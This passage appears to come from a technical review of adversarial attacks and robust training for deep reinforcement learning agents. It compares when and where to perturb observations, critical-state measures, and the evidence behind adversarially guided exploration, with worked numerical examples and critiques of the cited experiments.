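| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |

(The correct action has to vary from step to step in a way the agent doesn't know. The paper's description uses a single "good" action throughout; if that were always the same one, and the agent knew this, it could find it in two episodes.)

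The agent needs exponentially many samples only if it has to learn without observing the true states. Liu, Deng and colleagues prove this result for an agent that adapts to an unknown attacker after deployment. If the agent had first trained with true observations, it would have learned a lock of 20 choices within 21 episodes and could then repeat the combination without seeing the states. A trainer who runs a simulator knows the true states and can give them to the learning algorithm, even while the policy acts on corrupted ones.

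The attack is also much stronger than those in most experiments. Nakanishi and colleagues note that most related research keeps the perturbed observation within a small distance of the true state. Liu, Deng and colleagues point out that their construction requires two states to look alike despite having very different rewards and transitions, so the result may not apply when perturbations are small and the environment behaves similarly in nearby states. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) support this view in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, where they prove that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially if observations meet a formal condition for carrying some information about the hidden state. An image with each pixel altered by one brightness level probably still carries a great deal of that information, although their result doesn't cover an attacker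 who changes tactics as the agent learns.

### How often and where observations disappear

The dummy-state attack perturbs every state at the same rate, but that rate is 1, so the agent never sees an unperturbed state. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023) studied observations that go missing at random when the agent knows which ones are missing. As long as each step's observation has some chance of getting through, regret (the total return lost during learning, compared with the best policy that faces the same gaps) grows only polynomially with the horizon.

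The rate still matters. To learn about a transition, the agent has to see the states on both sides of it. If each observation disappears with probability p, this happens with probability (1 − p)², or 36% of the time at p = 0.4 and 4% at p = 0.8. Chen and colleagues' limit on regret contains the factor

$$\left\lceil \frac{1}{-\log\left(1-(1-p)^2\right)} \right\rceil$$

which is 3 at p = 0.4 and 25 at p = 0.8. It rises without limit as p approaches 1, and nothing special happens at one half, the threshold that Behzadan and Hsu proposed.

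In the lock, the number of episodes needed can also depend on which observations the attacker hides, even at a fixed rate. Suppose there are 20 choices and the attacker hides 10 of the 19 observations between them. If it hides every other one, the agent has to find the choices in pairs. Each pair has four combinations and causes at most three failures, so the agent needs at most 31 episodes. If the attacker hides ten in a row, the agent has to find 11 choices at once, out of 2,048 combinations, and may need 2,057 episodes. A selective scheme can therefore need more samples than an even one if the states it selects tend to follow one another. The example doesn't refute the case for targeting critical states, because every step of the lock is equally critical.

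Regret bounds are lower when a different kind of attack is confined to a few steps. In *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) let an adversary rewrite the environment's transition rules in every episode, but only at Λ fixed steps out of H. The agent always sees the true states. Their upper bounds on regret are exponential in Λ rather than in H. If the vulnerable steps are consecutive, for example, one bound grows with the square root of $A^{\Lambda+1}$, where A is the number of actions. With two actions and 20 steps, this factor is 8 if the adversary controls 5 steps and 1,024 if it controls 19. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) proved in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that an exponential cost is unavoidable when the adversary controls every step.

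True observations therefore don't guarantee that an agent will learn from few samples. Learning under random takeover takes few samples because the environment's rules also stay the same from one episode to the next, so experience from early episodes remains valid. Schlisselberg and colleagues' result is not direct evidence for selective training, because the reduction in samples comes from perturbing fewer steps, and the agent is protected only at those steps.

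### From these bounds to neural networks

The formulas omit constants and logarithms that can be very large. For a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode and an accuracy of 0.1, each term of the ARRLC formula comes to 2 million episodes. The omitted squared logarithm multiplies that by more than 500 if δ is 0.05. A selective scheme that needed only a tenth as many samples as a blanket one would be very valuable in practice, but a comparison of growth rates would show no difference between them.

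They also count states one by one, as if the agent learned nothing about a state from experience in similar ones. Cart-pole has infinitely many states, but dividing each of its four numbers into 10 intervals gives 10,000. With 500 steps per episode and an accuracy of 5 points, SAH³/ξ² alone is then 100 billion episodes. DQN agents learn the task in a tiny fraction of that because a neural network generalizes between similar states. Generalization can also spread damage, since an update from a perturbed step in one state changes the Q-values of others.

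Computing time is a separate question from the number of samples. Chen and colleagues' method can learn from a modest number of episodes and still need exponential time to compute which actions to take. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard in general if the attacker can alter observations, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Without observation attacks, an optimal defence that depends only on the current state can be computed efficiently.

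Training by gradient descent further increases the number of samples needed. ARRLC recalculates its whole policy after each episode from everything it has recorded, whereas a DQN agent adjusts its network only gradually. ARRLC's records are also all accurate, because each contains the true state and the action that was played, so a takeover adds one more valid example of how the environment works. Perturbed observations, however, leave false records in a DQN agent's replay memory. These could make blanket perturbation require many more samples even though uniform takeover requires few extra, and the SAH³/ξ² result doesn't cover them.

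## Which states matter most, and how can they be found?

Selective perturbation assumes that mistakes in some states cost an agent far more than mistakes in others, and that a trainer can find those states. Most of the evidence comes from research on attacks rather than on training. An attacker who wants to escape notice tries to ruin a trained agent's return with as few perturbations as possible, and so has to decide when to make them. (These studies count perturbations. They don't measure how many environment steps an agent would need to learn from them.)

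### Value and preference

Kos and Song timed their attack by V(s), the agent's estimate of the reward still to come. Their agent had learned to play Pong with A3C, which trains a policy and a value estimate together. The attacker applied FGSM to a frame only when V(s) was above 1.4, reasoning that a high value means the agent is close to scoring. This took about 120 perturbations per game. Perturbing every tenth frame took about as many, roughly 125, but did much less damage.

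In another test, the attacker calculated a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the frames in between. This worked as well as calculating a new one for every frame and needed only a tenth of the calculations, but it still perturbed every frame.

A high value doesn't mean that the next action matters. If a Pong agent has just hit a ball that its opponent can't reach, it will score whatever it does next. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore measured how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst:

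$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(s,a) - \min_a \pi(s,a)$$

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. A DQN agent has Q-values instead of probabilities, so they converted one into the other with a softmax:

$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/T}}$$

The temperature T, set to 1, controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best action. Whenever c(s) reaches a threshold β, the attacker perturbs the observation to push the agent towards its least preferred action. In Pong, c(s) is small while the ball is far away and large when the ball is about to pass the paddle.

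This rule is a shortcut, since an episode of L steps has 2^L possible sets of steps to attack, far too many to try. Even so, across five Atari games, Lin and colleagues needed to attack only about 25% of steps on average to lower the return as much as attacking every step did.

### A case where the measures disagree

Suppose a delivery robot can go left, right or straight on, and its Q-values are exactly right. Near the end of its route, any action will do. At a fork, one of the three roads is a shortcut. When an obstacle is directly ahead, the robot can pass it on either side, but it will crash if it goes straight on.

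| State | Q-values | Value | Preference gap (T = 1) | Loss from the worst action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home stretch | 20, 19.5, 19.5 | 20 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| Fork | 6, 2, 2 | 6 | 0.95 | 4 |
| Obstacle | 10, 10, 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 10 |

An attacker limited to one perturbation would use it on the home stretch if guided by value, and at the fork if guided by the preference gap, but it would do the most damage at the obstacle. The preference gap underrates the obstacle because the robot has two good ways around it and splits its probability between them, so neither gets more than 0.5. Raising the temperature T to 10 corrects the order in this case, with gaps of 0.27 for the obstacle, 0.14 for the fork and 0.02 for the home stretch. At high temperatures, the gap becomes roughly proportional to the difference between the best and worst Q-values.

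The entropy of the action probabilities has a similar weakness. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) proposes it for agents that learn by imitating recorded behaviour:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(s,a)\,\log \pi(s,a)$$

Low entropy means that the agent gives high probability to only a few actions, as on a sharp bend, and the attacker attacks in those states. For the robot, the entropy is 0.18 at the fork and 0.69 at the obstacle, so this attacker would also choose the fork.

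*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2020) defines the importance of a state directly from its Q-values, as their variance across actions, with every action counted equally. It calls the top 10% of states critical. The variance is 22.2 at the obstacle, 3.6 at the fork and 0.06 on the home stretch, which agrees with the losses in the table.

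None of these measures is the loss itself. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define "true criticality" as the return that an agent can expect to lose if it takes n random actions in a row, starting at step t:

$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R]$$

The policy π′ is the same as π except that it acts at random for those n steps. Grushin and colleagues treat the preference gap as a proxy for this quantity, one that can be high when little is at stake or low when a lot is. Researchers often judge such a proxy by how much damage an attack does when guided by it. Grushin and colleagues point out that this test reveals false alarms but tends to miss critical states that the proxy fails to flag. An attacker can succeed without finding every critical state, but the agent stays unprotected in any that its trainer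 misses.

Measuring true criticality takes many samples. The procedure saves the simulator's state, runs the agent from that state many times with random actions at the start, and averages the loss. Rewards far in the future count for little, so each run can stop after h steps, where $\gamma^h$ is the accepted error. With γ = 0.99 and an accepted error of 1%, h is 459. A hundred runs would take 45,900 environment steps to assess a single state.

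A proxy that takes little compute can still be useful. In the Atari game Beamrider, Grushin and colleagues converted the preference gap into a safety margin, the number of random actions an agent can take before its loss is likely to exceed a set tolerance. The 5% of steps with the smallest margins contained 47% of the agent's failures, about nine times as many as a random 5% of steps would contain.

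### Looking ahead

A mistake may do its damage several steps later. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that delayed damage by simulating it. Their attacker first trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. At each step t it then does the following:

1. It predicts where the agent will be at step t + M if left alone.
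2. It lists possible sequences of wrong actions for the next N steps, and predicts where the agent would be at step t + M after each.
3. It scores each sequence by how far it would move the agent, using a danger function D written for the task: $|D(s'_{t+M}) - D(s_{t+M})|$.
4. If a score exceeds a threshold, the attacker perturbs the next N observations to bring about that sequence. Otherwise it waits one step and starts again.

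In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, the danger function is the distance from the centre of the road. The attacker tried 200 steering angles at each step and looked three steps ahead. One well-timed perturbation was usually enough to make the car collide or lose control. In Pong and Breakout, two were enough to make the agent miss the ball.

Sun and colleagues also ran the preference-gap attack. It needed 6 perturbations in Pong, 5 in Breakout and about 80 in TORCS, which was 20% of an episode. In TORCS it tended to attack on straight stretches, while the look-ahead attack favoured the approach to corners, where the car is unstable. They explain that the agent earns more reward on the straights and so has strong preferences there, even though a mistake is easy to correct. We would expect this error from the robot example, and because of it the preference-gap attack needed about 80 times as many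 perturbations in TORCS as the look-ahead attack.

Their counts look far lower than Kos and Song's 120 partly because they measure a smaller effect. Two perturbations make the Pong agent lose one ball, and a game is played to 21 points. At that rate, an attacker would need about 42 perturbations to make the agent lose a game 21–0.

The danger function requires knowledge of the task, so Sun and colleagues also trained an "antagonist", an adversary that decides when to perturb and which action to induce. Its reward is the negative of the agent's, and it can perturb at most N times per episode. It needed 3 perturbations per life in the two Atari games. On simulated robots, it needed 1 for the hopper, 2 for an inverted pendulum, 3 for a two-legged walker and 5 for half-cheetah.

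Finding these moments took far more experience than exploiting them. Each antagonist for the robots trained for 8 million frames, and the look-ahead attack's prediction network trained on about 20 million. A trainer could reuse frames from the agent's own training for the prediction network, as Sun and colleagues did, but the antagonist has to learn from new episodes, as RARL's adversary does.

Look-ahead estimates can be used to set the probability of attacking at each step. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) predicts how much an attack starting at each of the next few steps would reduce the Q-values of a team of agents, and gives steps with larger predicted reductions a higher chance of being chosen. A temperature setting controls how much the chances differ. At a very high temperature they are almost equal, which amounts to blanket perturbation.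 A trainer could therefore move gradually from blanket to selective perturbation by lowering the temperature as the estimates improve.

### An adversary that pays for each perturbation

An experimenter can penalize the adversary for each perturbation instead of capping the number. In *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) trained a DQN adversary against cart-pole agents. At each step, the adversary could leave the agent alone or make it take the action with the lowest Q-value. Each intervention reduced the adversary's reward by 1, and at the end of the episode the adversary received 500 minus the agent's return. Behzadan and Hsu assumed that every perturbation succeeds, so they measured the effect of bad actions but not how small a change to the observation could cause them.

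| Agent's training algorithm | Perturbations per episode | Return lost |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.95 | 491.15 |
| PPO2 | 7.72 | 490.47 |
| A2C | 8.71 | 488.16 |

The largest loss that the adversary achieved in training was 492, so about 7 perturbations did nearly the maximum damage to the DQN agent. The attack was hardly sparse, though, because the agent earns 1 per step, so a loss of 491 out of 500 means that the episode lasted about 9 steps, and the adversary perturbed nearly 80% of them. A second experiment, in which the penalty for each perturbation beyond the fifth was five times as large, gives better evidence that a few perturbations can do most of the damage. With five perturbations, the DQN agent still lost 462.5, which implies episodes of about 37 steps. The PPO2 agent lost 268.2 and the A2C agent 224, so the effect of a few well-timed perturbations varied a good deal between agents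 that were all competent at the same task.

Behzadan and Hsu also found that most perturbations came in the first steps of the episode. They write that this contradicts an assumption they attribute to Lin and colleagues, that attacks work best near the terminal state.

 

Lin and colleagues' rule depends on the state rather than on how much of the episode has passed, so they don't make this assumption. In Pong, for example, the ball approaches the paddle throughout the game. The finding couldn't contradict the assumption anyway, because in a 9-step episode the early steps are also among the last before the terminal state.

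The adversary's reward would favour an early attack even if the pole were equally vulnerable throughout. Suppose the adversary can always topple the pole in 9 steps with 7 perturbations. It then collects 491 − 7 = 484 if it starts at once, but 391 − 7 = 384 if it waits 100 steps.

On this benchmark, an attacker that waits for a large preference gap might never act against an agent that keeps the pole near upright, because the two Q-values are close there. The learned adversary succeeded by causing several mistakes in a row that each did little harm but together did a lot. Comparing c(s) at the steps it chose with c(s) at other steps would show how often the two approaches disagree.

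### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

The best moment to attack also depends on the agent. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, trained an adversary to jam the link between a controller and a machine. While the link is jammed, the machine repeats the last command it received. On cart-pole, against a standard controller that issues a command every 0.04 seconds, the adversary began jamming at the first opportunity in every episode. Against a learned controller that chooses how long to wait between commands, the adversary let the pole drift for about 0.24 seconds in a typical episode, then jammed the link until the pole fell.

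Waiting helped the adversary against that second controller. It needed 0.40 seconds of jamming on average, compared with 0.91 for a rule that jams whenever it predicts that the next moment will make the machine less stable. Haroon and colleagues deliberately did not hold their adversary to this rule, because jamming a balanced machine may be necessary to unbalance it even if it does no immediate harm. Learned timing did worse than bursts at a fixed rhythm against two controllers for a simulated quadrotor. The learned adversary needed 1.07 and 1.24 seconds of jamming, while the fixed bursts needed about 0.6.

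Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, allowed at most 4 perturbations in driving episodes of up to 30 steps. Their adversary used about 3 and caused collisions in 56% to 83% of episodes, depending on the driving agent and the road layout. Without an attack, the rate was 2% or less. They note that a tight limit on perturbations makes the adversary harder to train, since it gets few chances to explore. Against one agent, an adversary trained from scratch caused collisions in 39% of episodes, with large differences between runs. Guidance from earlier successful attacks raised this to 81%.

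Fan and colleagues trained each adversary for 512,000 steps, while the driving agents had trained for only 14,000. If a trainer used such an adversary to reduce the number of samples the agent needs, the adversary would take about 37 times as many steps to learn when to attack as the agent took to learn to drive.

Other recent work doesn't select moments at all. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, perturb every step, but choose each perturbation in the light of earlier ones. They score a perturbation δ by its advantage, A = Q(s, a, δ) − V(s, a), which measures how much more damage it does than expected in that state. To limit the effect of overestimates, they shrink large scores:

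$$\tilde A = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda |A|}$$

With λ = 1, an advantage of 1 becomes 0.5 and an advantage of 10 becomes 0.91. The score compares perturbations within a state, so it doesn't identify which states are critical.

In Breakout, this attack cut the returns of four agents from 356–427 to 6–8. He and colleagues also tested older attacks, with mixed results for the timed ones. When the attacker knew the agent's network, the preference-gap attack did less damage than FGSM applied at every step against all four agents, but the attack of Kos and Song did slightly more against three. When the attacker had to work from a substitute network, both timed attacks did more damage than FGSM. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that timed attacks do less damage than FGSM because critical states are hard to locate. Some of the attacks also calculate their perturbations differently,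 so the comparison doesn't isolate timing.

### Poor estimates early in training

The attacks on value and preference target trained agents. A trainer who perturbs selectively from the start has to rely on Q-values that the agent is still learning, and these can be uninformative early on. In Karino and colleagues' test maze, for example, cliffs fill the middle column except for one cell, which the agent must pass through to reach the goal. The only rewards are −1 for falling and +1 for reaching the goal. If all Q-values start at zero, their variance is zero in every state until the agent first falls or reaches the goal, so until then variance can't distinguish the gap from any other cell.

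Errors also distort the selection, because states with overestimated gaps are more likely to pass a threshold. Suppose 50 of 1,000 states are critical, with a true gap of 5 between the best and worst Q-values, and the other states have a true gap of 1. The trainer perturbs wherever the estimated gap exceeds 4. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the trainer selects about 42 critical states and 1 ordinary one. If the standard deviation is 4, it selects about 30 critical states and 215 ordinary ones. Only 12% of the selected states are then critical, not much better than the 5% that a blanket scheme would reach if the agent visited all states equally often.

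Starting with a trained agent, as most adversarial training does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2022) discusses a version of the variance measure that weights each action by the probability that the agent takes it. Under that definition, the critical states change as the agent improves, and they would also change during adversarial training. Perturbed records in the replay memory could also distort the Q-values that the trainer uses to find these states.

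### Damage and learning

The state where an attack does most damage need not be the one where practice helps most. What the agent gains from practice depends on how much its error rate can fall. Suppose a mistake costs 100 in one state, and that practice there lowers the attacker's success rate from 100% to 95%, perhaps because the perturbation hides information that the agent can't do without. Suppose a mistake costs 20 in another state, and that practice lowers the success rate from 80% to 10%. An attacker would prefer the first state, where it can expect to take away 100 instead of 16. But practice saves the agent only 5 per visit there, and 14 in the second state. (Perturbations in the first state might still teach the agent to stay away from it.)

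Wang and Liu's warning about attacks that leave an agent nothing to learn from applies here too. An agent trained against the cart-pole adversary that ends episodes in 9 steps would rarely practise recovering from a small disturbance.

Karino and colleagues made their agent choose its highest-rated action 95% of the time in critical states, leaving 5% for exploration in case its estimates were wrong. They let it explore more elsewhere to keep the overall amount of exploration about the same. In the cliff maze, the median number of environment steps needed to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 to 6,450 over 100 runs. The placement of random mistakes can therefore greatly affect sample efficiency, but the agent learned faster with fewer mistakes in critical states, whereas a scheme that targets those states would add more. However, the maze agent was still learning its task and was not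 being trained for robustness.

There is also some evidence that practice in critical states helps, although the learner in this case is the attacker. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained attackers in the ordinary way, then gave them further training focused on states identified as critical. Their success rates rose in all six test environments. The paper compares the same attackers before and after the further training, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra practice rather than its focus on critical states.

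## Does adversarially guided exploration save samples?

Behzadan and Hsu proposed adversarially guided exploration (AGE) as a remedy for blanket perturbation. AGE makes a DQN agent favour low-valued actions when it explores, so the agent gets more practice with the mistakes an attacker would try to cause. The rest of the DQN algorithm stays the same.

### How AGE chooses an action

An ε-greedy agent with two actions takes the worse one on a fraction ε/2 of its steps, because half of its random choices are the better action. Boltzmann exploration instead gives higher-rated actions higher probabilities, using the softmax rule from Lin and colleagues' attack. With Q-values of 10 and 8 and a temperature of 1, the agent takes the worse action 12% of the time.

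AGE combines the two methods and reverses the preference. It first computes the "adversarial significance" of each action a in the current state s:

$$\zeta(s,a) = \frac{\exp\left(\left[\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)\right]/\epsilon\right)}{\sum_b \exp\left(\left[\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,b)\right]/\epsilon\right)}$$

The difference in brackets is the return that the agent expects to lose by taking a instead of its best action. But the maximum is the same for every action in a state, so it contributes the same factor to the numerator and to each term of the denominator, and it cancels:

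$$\zeta(s,a) = \frac{e^{-Q(s,a)/\epsilon}}{\sum_b e^{-Q(s,b)/\epsilon}}$$

This is Boltzmann exploration with a minus sign. With Q-values of 10 and 8, the worse action now has a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 1, and almost 1 at a temperature of 0.1. (The printed formula divides only the second Q-value by ε, but the maximum cancels on that reading too.)

At each step, the algorithm does the following:

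1. It computes ζ for every action in the current state.
2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1.
3. If the number is at most ε, the agent takes an action drawn according to ζ.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

The exploration rate ε therefore also serves as the temperature. As ε falls during training, the agent explores less often, but when it does, it more reliably picks the action it rates worst. In cart-pole, this can at most double the number of wrong pushes. At ε = 0.02, an ε-greedy agent makes about 10 wrong pushes in 1,000 steps, and an AGE agent makes up to 20.

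Behzadan and Hsu chose the Boltzmann form to preserve a property of ε-greedy exploration called GLIE (greedy in the limit with infinite exploration). An agent with this property gradually stops exploring, yet still tries every action infinitely often in any state it keeps visiting. With more than two actions, AGE can lose the property. Suppose an agent rates three actions at 10, 9 and 8, these estimates stay fixed, and ε is 1/n on the nth visit to the state. The probability of exploring the middle action on that visit is then at most

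$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-n}$$

These probabilities add up to less than 0.46 over infinitely many visits, so the agent will probably never try the middle action. Under ε-greedy exploration the corresponding probability is 1/(3n), and the sum grows without limit. An AGE agent that has underrated a good action may therefore never discover its error, unless it rates that action last. Cart-pole has only two actions, so experiments on it can't reveal this problem.

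### Mistakes without perturbed observations

AGE never alters what the agent observes. The agent sees the true state, deliberately takes a bad action, and stores an accurate record of the result. AGE's perturbation probability is therefore zero, which makes it neither blanket nor selective perturbation. Behzadan and Hsu say that it reduces the number of perturbed observations, which is true only because it uses none. A trainer could combine AGE with an adversary that perturbs observations to induce the actions AGE selects, but the published algorithm does not do this.

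AGE records observations accurately, so true and false observations don't conflict in the replay memory. But without altered inputs, AGE does not augment the training data, so there is little reason to expect an AGE agent's network to resist FGSM any better than an ordinary one.

Wrong pushes can teach the agent to recover from mistakes. A competent cart-pole agent keeps the pole near upright and seldom sees it lean far, so its Q-values for leaning poles may be poor. Wrong pushes give it experience of those states. At ε = 0.02, though, an AGE agent makes two wrong pushes in a row only about once in 2,500 steps (0.02²), compared with once in 10,000 for an ε-greedy agent. Neither would face anything in training like the learned adversary from the same researchers' benchmark, which forced about seven wrong pushes in nine steps.

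The agent makes most of its exploratory mistakes early. The AGE paper's settings for the DQN agent lower ε to 0.02 over the first 10,000 of 100,000 training steps. If the AGE agent followed the same schedule, it explored heavily only while its Q-values were still unreliable, when the action it rated worst might well have been the right one. Over the remaining 90,000 steps, it would have taken its lowest-rated action about 1,800 times. An adversary with p = 0.2 that always succeeded would have caused 18,000 mistakes in the same period.

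AGE also doesn't teach an agent to avoid places where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. The DQN target uses the highest Q-value in the next state, whatever the agent will actually do there, so both AGE and ε-greedy teach the agent what return to expect if it acts perfectly from then on. An agent with exact Q-values would therefore choose the same route along a cliff whichever method it had explored with. AGE can still make the estimates more accurate in states that follow mistakes.

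*Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) changes the learning target but not the exploration rule. The new target replaces the highest Q-value in the next state with the same mix of best and worst Q-values as in Tessler and colleagues' model of random takeover. The weight on the worst, κ, is the assumed probability that an attacker will take control. In a grid world with puddles, agents trained this way stayed further from the water as κ increased. They explored with ordinary ε-greedy and didn't need to experience an attack during training.

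### The same exploration rate in every state

Behzadan and Hsu's complaint was that some states matter more than others. AGE doesn't act on that difference directly. Its significance values add up to 1 within each state, so they can rank the actions within a state but not the states themselves. The agent explores with the same probability ε in every state.

The chance of an actual mistake does vary a little. The table below gives the per-step probability that an agent takes the worse of two actions, for states with different gaps between the two actions' Q-values.

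| Gap between Q-values | AGE, ε = 1 | AGE, ε = 0.02 | ε-greedy, ε = 1 | ε-greedy, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.020 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.020 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.020 | 0.50 | 0.010 |

At the start of training, AGE distinguishes to some extent between states with small and large gaps. By the time ε reaches 0.02, it treats a gap of 0.1 the same as a gap of 10. Q-values in cart-pole can approach 100 with the paper's discount factor of 0.99, so a gap of 0.1 could easily be an estimation error. AGE therefore almost stops distinguishing between states just when the Q-values have become good enough to support the distinction.

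AGE's behaviour also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, all the gaps grow tenfold, and AGE becomes much more likely to pick the worst action at the same ε. Setting the temperature is a known difficulty with ordinary Boltzmann exploration. *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (2021) gives it as one reason softmax agents did worse than ε-greedy agents under attack.

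A trainer could direct practice towards critical states by making the exploration rate depend on the gap, for example by exploring ten times as often where the gap is 10 as where it is 1. Karino and colleagues also varied the rate by state, but they explored less in critical states.

### The cart-pole evidence

Behzadan and Hsu tested AGE only on cart-pole. They report that training converged and was noticeably more stable than with ε-greedy exploration. They then trained their cost-charging adversary against the finished agent. In the same number of training steps, this adversary caused less regret and used more perturbations than an identical one trained against an ε-greedy agent. It also had not converged after 100,000 steps, whereas the other converged at around 90,000. They conclude that the AGE agent is more resilient.

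Lower regret at a higher cost would be good evidence of resilience, but the text gives no numbers for either, and the scales of the plots are hard to reconcile with that result.

| Plot labelled as | Steps shown | Regret scale | Perturbations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary against ε-greedy agent | up to 160,000 | 380 to 480 | 10 to 50 |
| Adversary against AGE agent | up to 100,000 | 450 to 490 | 7.5 to 25 |

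The text would fit these ranges better if the two labels were swapped. Swapping them would also match Behzadan and Hsu's benchmarking paper, in which an adversary with the same settings finished training against an ordinary DQN agent with an average regret of 491 and 7.13 perturbations per episode. If the labels are correct, the AGE agent may have been the easier target. Either way, both regret scales reach at least 480 out of a possible 500, which suggests that the adversary eventually took nearly all the reward from both agents.

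The convergence times are weak evidence of resilience. An adversary can learn slowly because of its random starting point or settings, and the benchmarking paper warns that its procedure may not reach the best possible attack. In that paper, the adversary took longer to converge against the DQN agent than against the A2C and PPO2 agents, yet the DQN agent was the least resilient of the three.

It is also unclear what the AGE agent was compared with. The results describe the ordinary agent as ε-greedy, but the table of settings lists parameter-space noise, the method NoisyNet uses. The AGE paper says it will compare AGE with both methods but reports results for only one. The omission matters because NoisyNet agents were more robust than ordinary DQN agents in earlier attack experiments on Atari games.

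### The claim about samples

Behzadan and Hsu use a different comparison to argue that AGE saves samples. They compare the training curve of the AGE agent with the recovery curves of agents attacked at p = 0.2 and p = 0.4, and conclude that AGE needs significantly fewer samples to converge.

These curves measure different things. The AGE agent's curve shows how quickly it learns cart-pole from scratch, with nothing perturbed. The other agents have already mastered the task, and their curves, plotted from step 200,000 to step 320,000, show how quickly they regain their return while an attack continues. By this comparison, ordinary training without an attack would probably also look more sample-efficient than adversarial training, even though it adds no robustness. To show a saving, the experiment would have to count the environment steps each method needs to reach the same return under attack,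 including the steps before the attack begins.

A fair test would give every method the same DQN agent and the same total number of steps, and would need at least four alternatives to AGE:

| Alternative | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| ε-greedy with the same ε | Measures the overall effect of AGE |
| ε-greedy with twice the ε | Matches the number of wrong pushes AGE can cause in a two-action task |
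| NoisyNet | Provides a baseline with some known resistance to attack |
| Blanket perturbation at several values of p | Tests whether practising mistakes can replace perturbed observations |

If the second alternative did as well as AGE, AGE's benefit would come from making more mistakes, and the significance formula would add nothing.

The experimenter would then attack all the finished agents in at least two ways. Forcing their actions would test whether they can recover from mistakes, and altering their observations would test whether their networks are easily misled. The cost-charging adversary only forces actions. The experimenter should also train that adversary several times against each agent and keep the most damaging result, so that one unlucky training run doesn't make an agent look resilient.

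Klima and colleagues offer a useful example of how to make these measurements, although their tasks were small grids. They reported average return over the first 100 episodes (averaged over 300 trials) separately from average return over 100,000 episodes (averaged over 10 trials), with confidence intervals. This distinguishes fast learning from a good final policy. In one experiment, they included attacks during training. In another, they trained the agents without attacks and then tested them at attack probabilities from 0.001 to 0.2. The AGE paper doesn't state how many training runs its curves represent.

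### Later work on similar ideas

There seems to be no published replication of AGE, nor any use of it outside cart-pole. Others have continued to work on robust exploration. Hsu and Pajic (2024), for example, treat the adversary as a second player in a zero-sum game and aim to keep reward high when something disturbs the agent's choice of action. (This is a different Hsu.)

The closest later method is in *Counteractive RL* (Korkmaz, 2026), which doesn't cite AGE. With probability ε, the agent takes the action with the lowest Q-value, as AGE does when its temperature approaches zero. Korkmaz tested the method on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 environment steps each and five random seeds. A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches human performance.

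| Exploration method | Median score | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-valued action | 0.093 | 0.376 |
| ε-greedy | 0.038 | 0.294 |
| NoisyNet | 0.046 | 0.191 |

The median is about two and a half times that of ε-greedy, an improvement of about 146%, not the 248% the paper states. This is still a large gain for the same number of steps, and it makes the idea of exploring with low-rated actions more plausible than the cart-pole results alone could.

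Korkmaz's explanation applies early in training, when Q-values are close to random. The lowest-rated action is then no worse on average than any other, but its estimate is unusually low, so the result is likely to exceed the estimate by more. Suppose the agent rates three actions at 3, 2 and 1, and all of them lead to a target of 2. The temporal-difference error is +1 for the lowest-rated action and averages 0 for a random one. Korkmaz proves that this difference is roughly the average Q-value in the state minus the lowest, provided that the Q-values carry little information about reward and that neighbouring states have similar values.

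This argument weakens as the estimates improve and the lowest-rated action becomes the worst one. AGE would then start to give agents practice in recovering from serious mistakes. Korkmaz measured only how well the agents learned to play, without attacking them. The Atari results therefore support the claim that AGE reduces the samples needed to learn a task, but they don't show that it makes an agent robust in fewer steps.

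## Does training against selective perturbations work better than perturbing every state?

AGE chooses which actions an agent practises, but not in which states. An adversary that learns when to attack can choose the states too. In *Keep on Going*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot against such an adversary and compared it with robots trained under constant attack. This is probably the most direct test so far of Behzadan and Hsu's complaint. Selective attack produced better robots, but it's less clear why, because the selective adversary also attacked less often and the comparison didn't count environment steps.

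### How the adversary picks its moments

The method, SA2RT (selective adversarial attack for robust training), runs in simulation on a model of the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 movable joints. Some policies use a map of the ground's height around the robot to make it walk at a commanded velocity over flat ground, slopes and stairs. Others make it copy recorded human movements, including dances.

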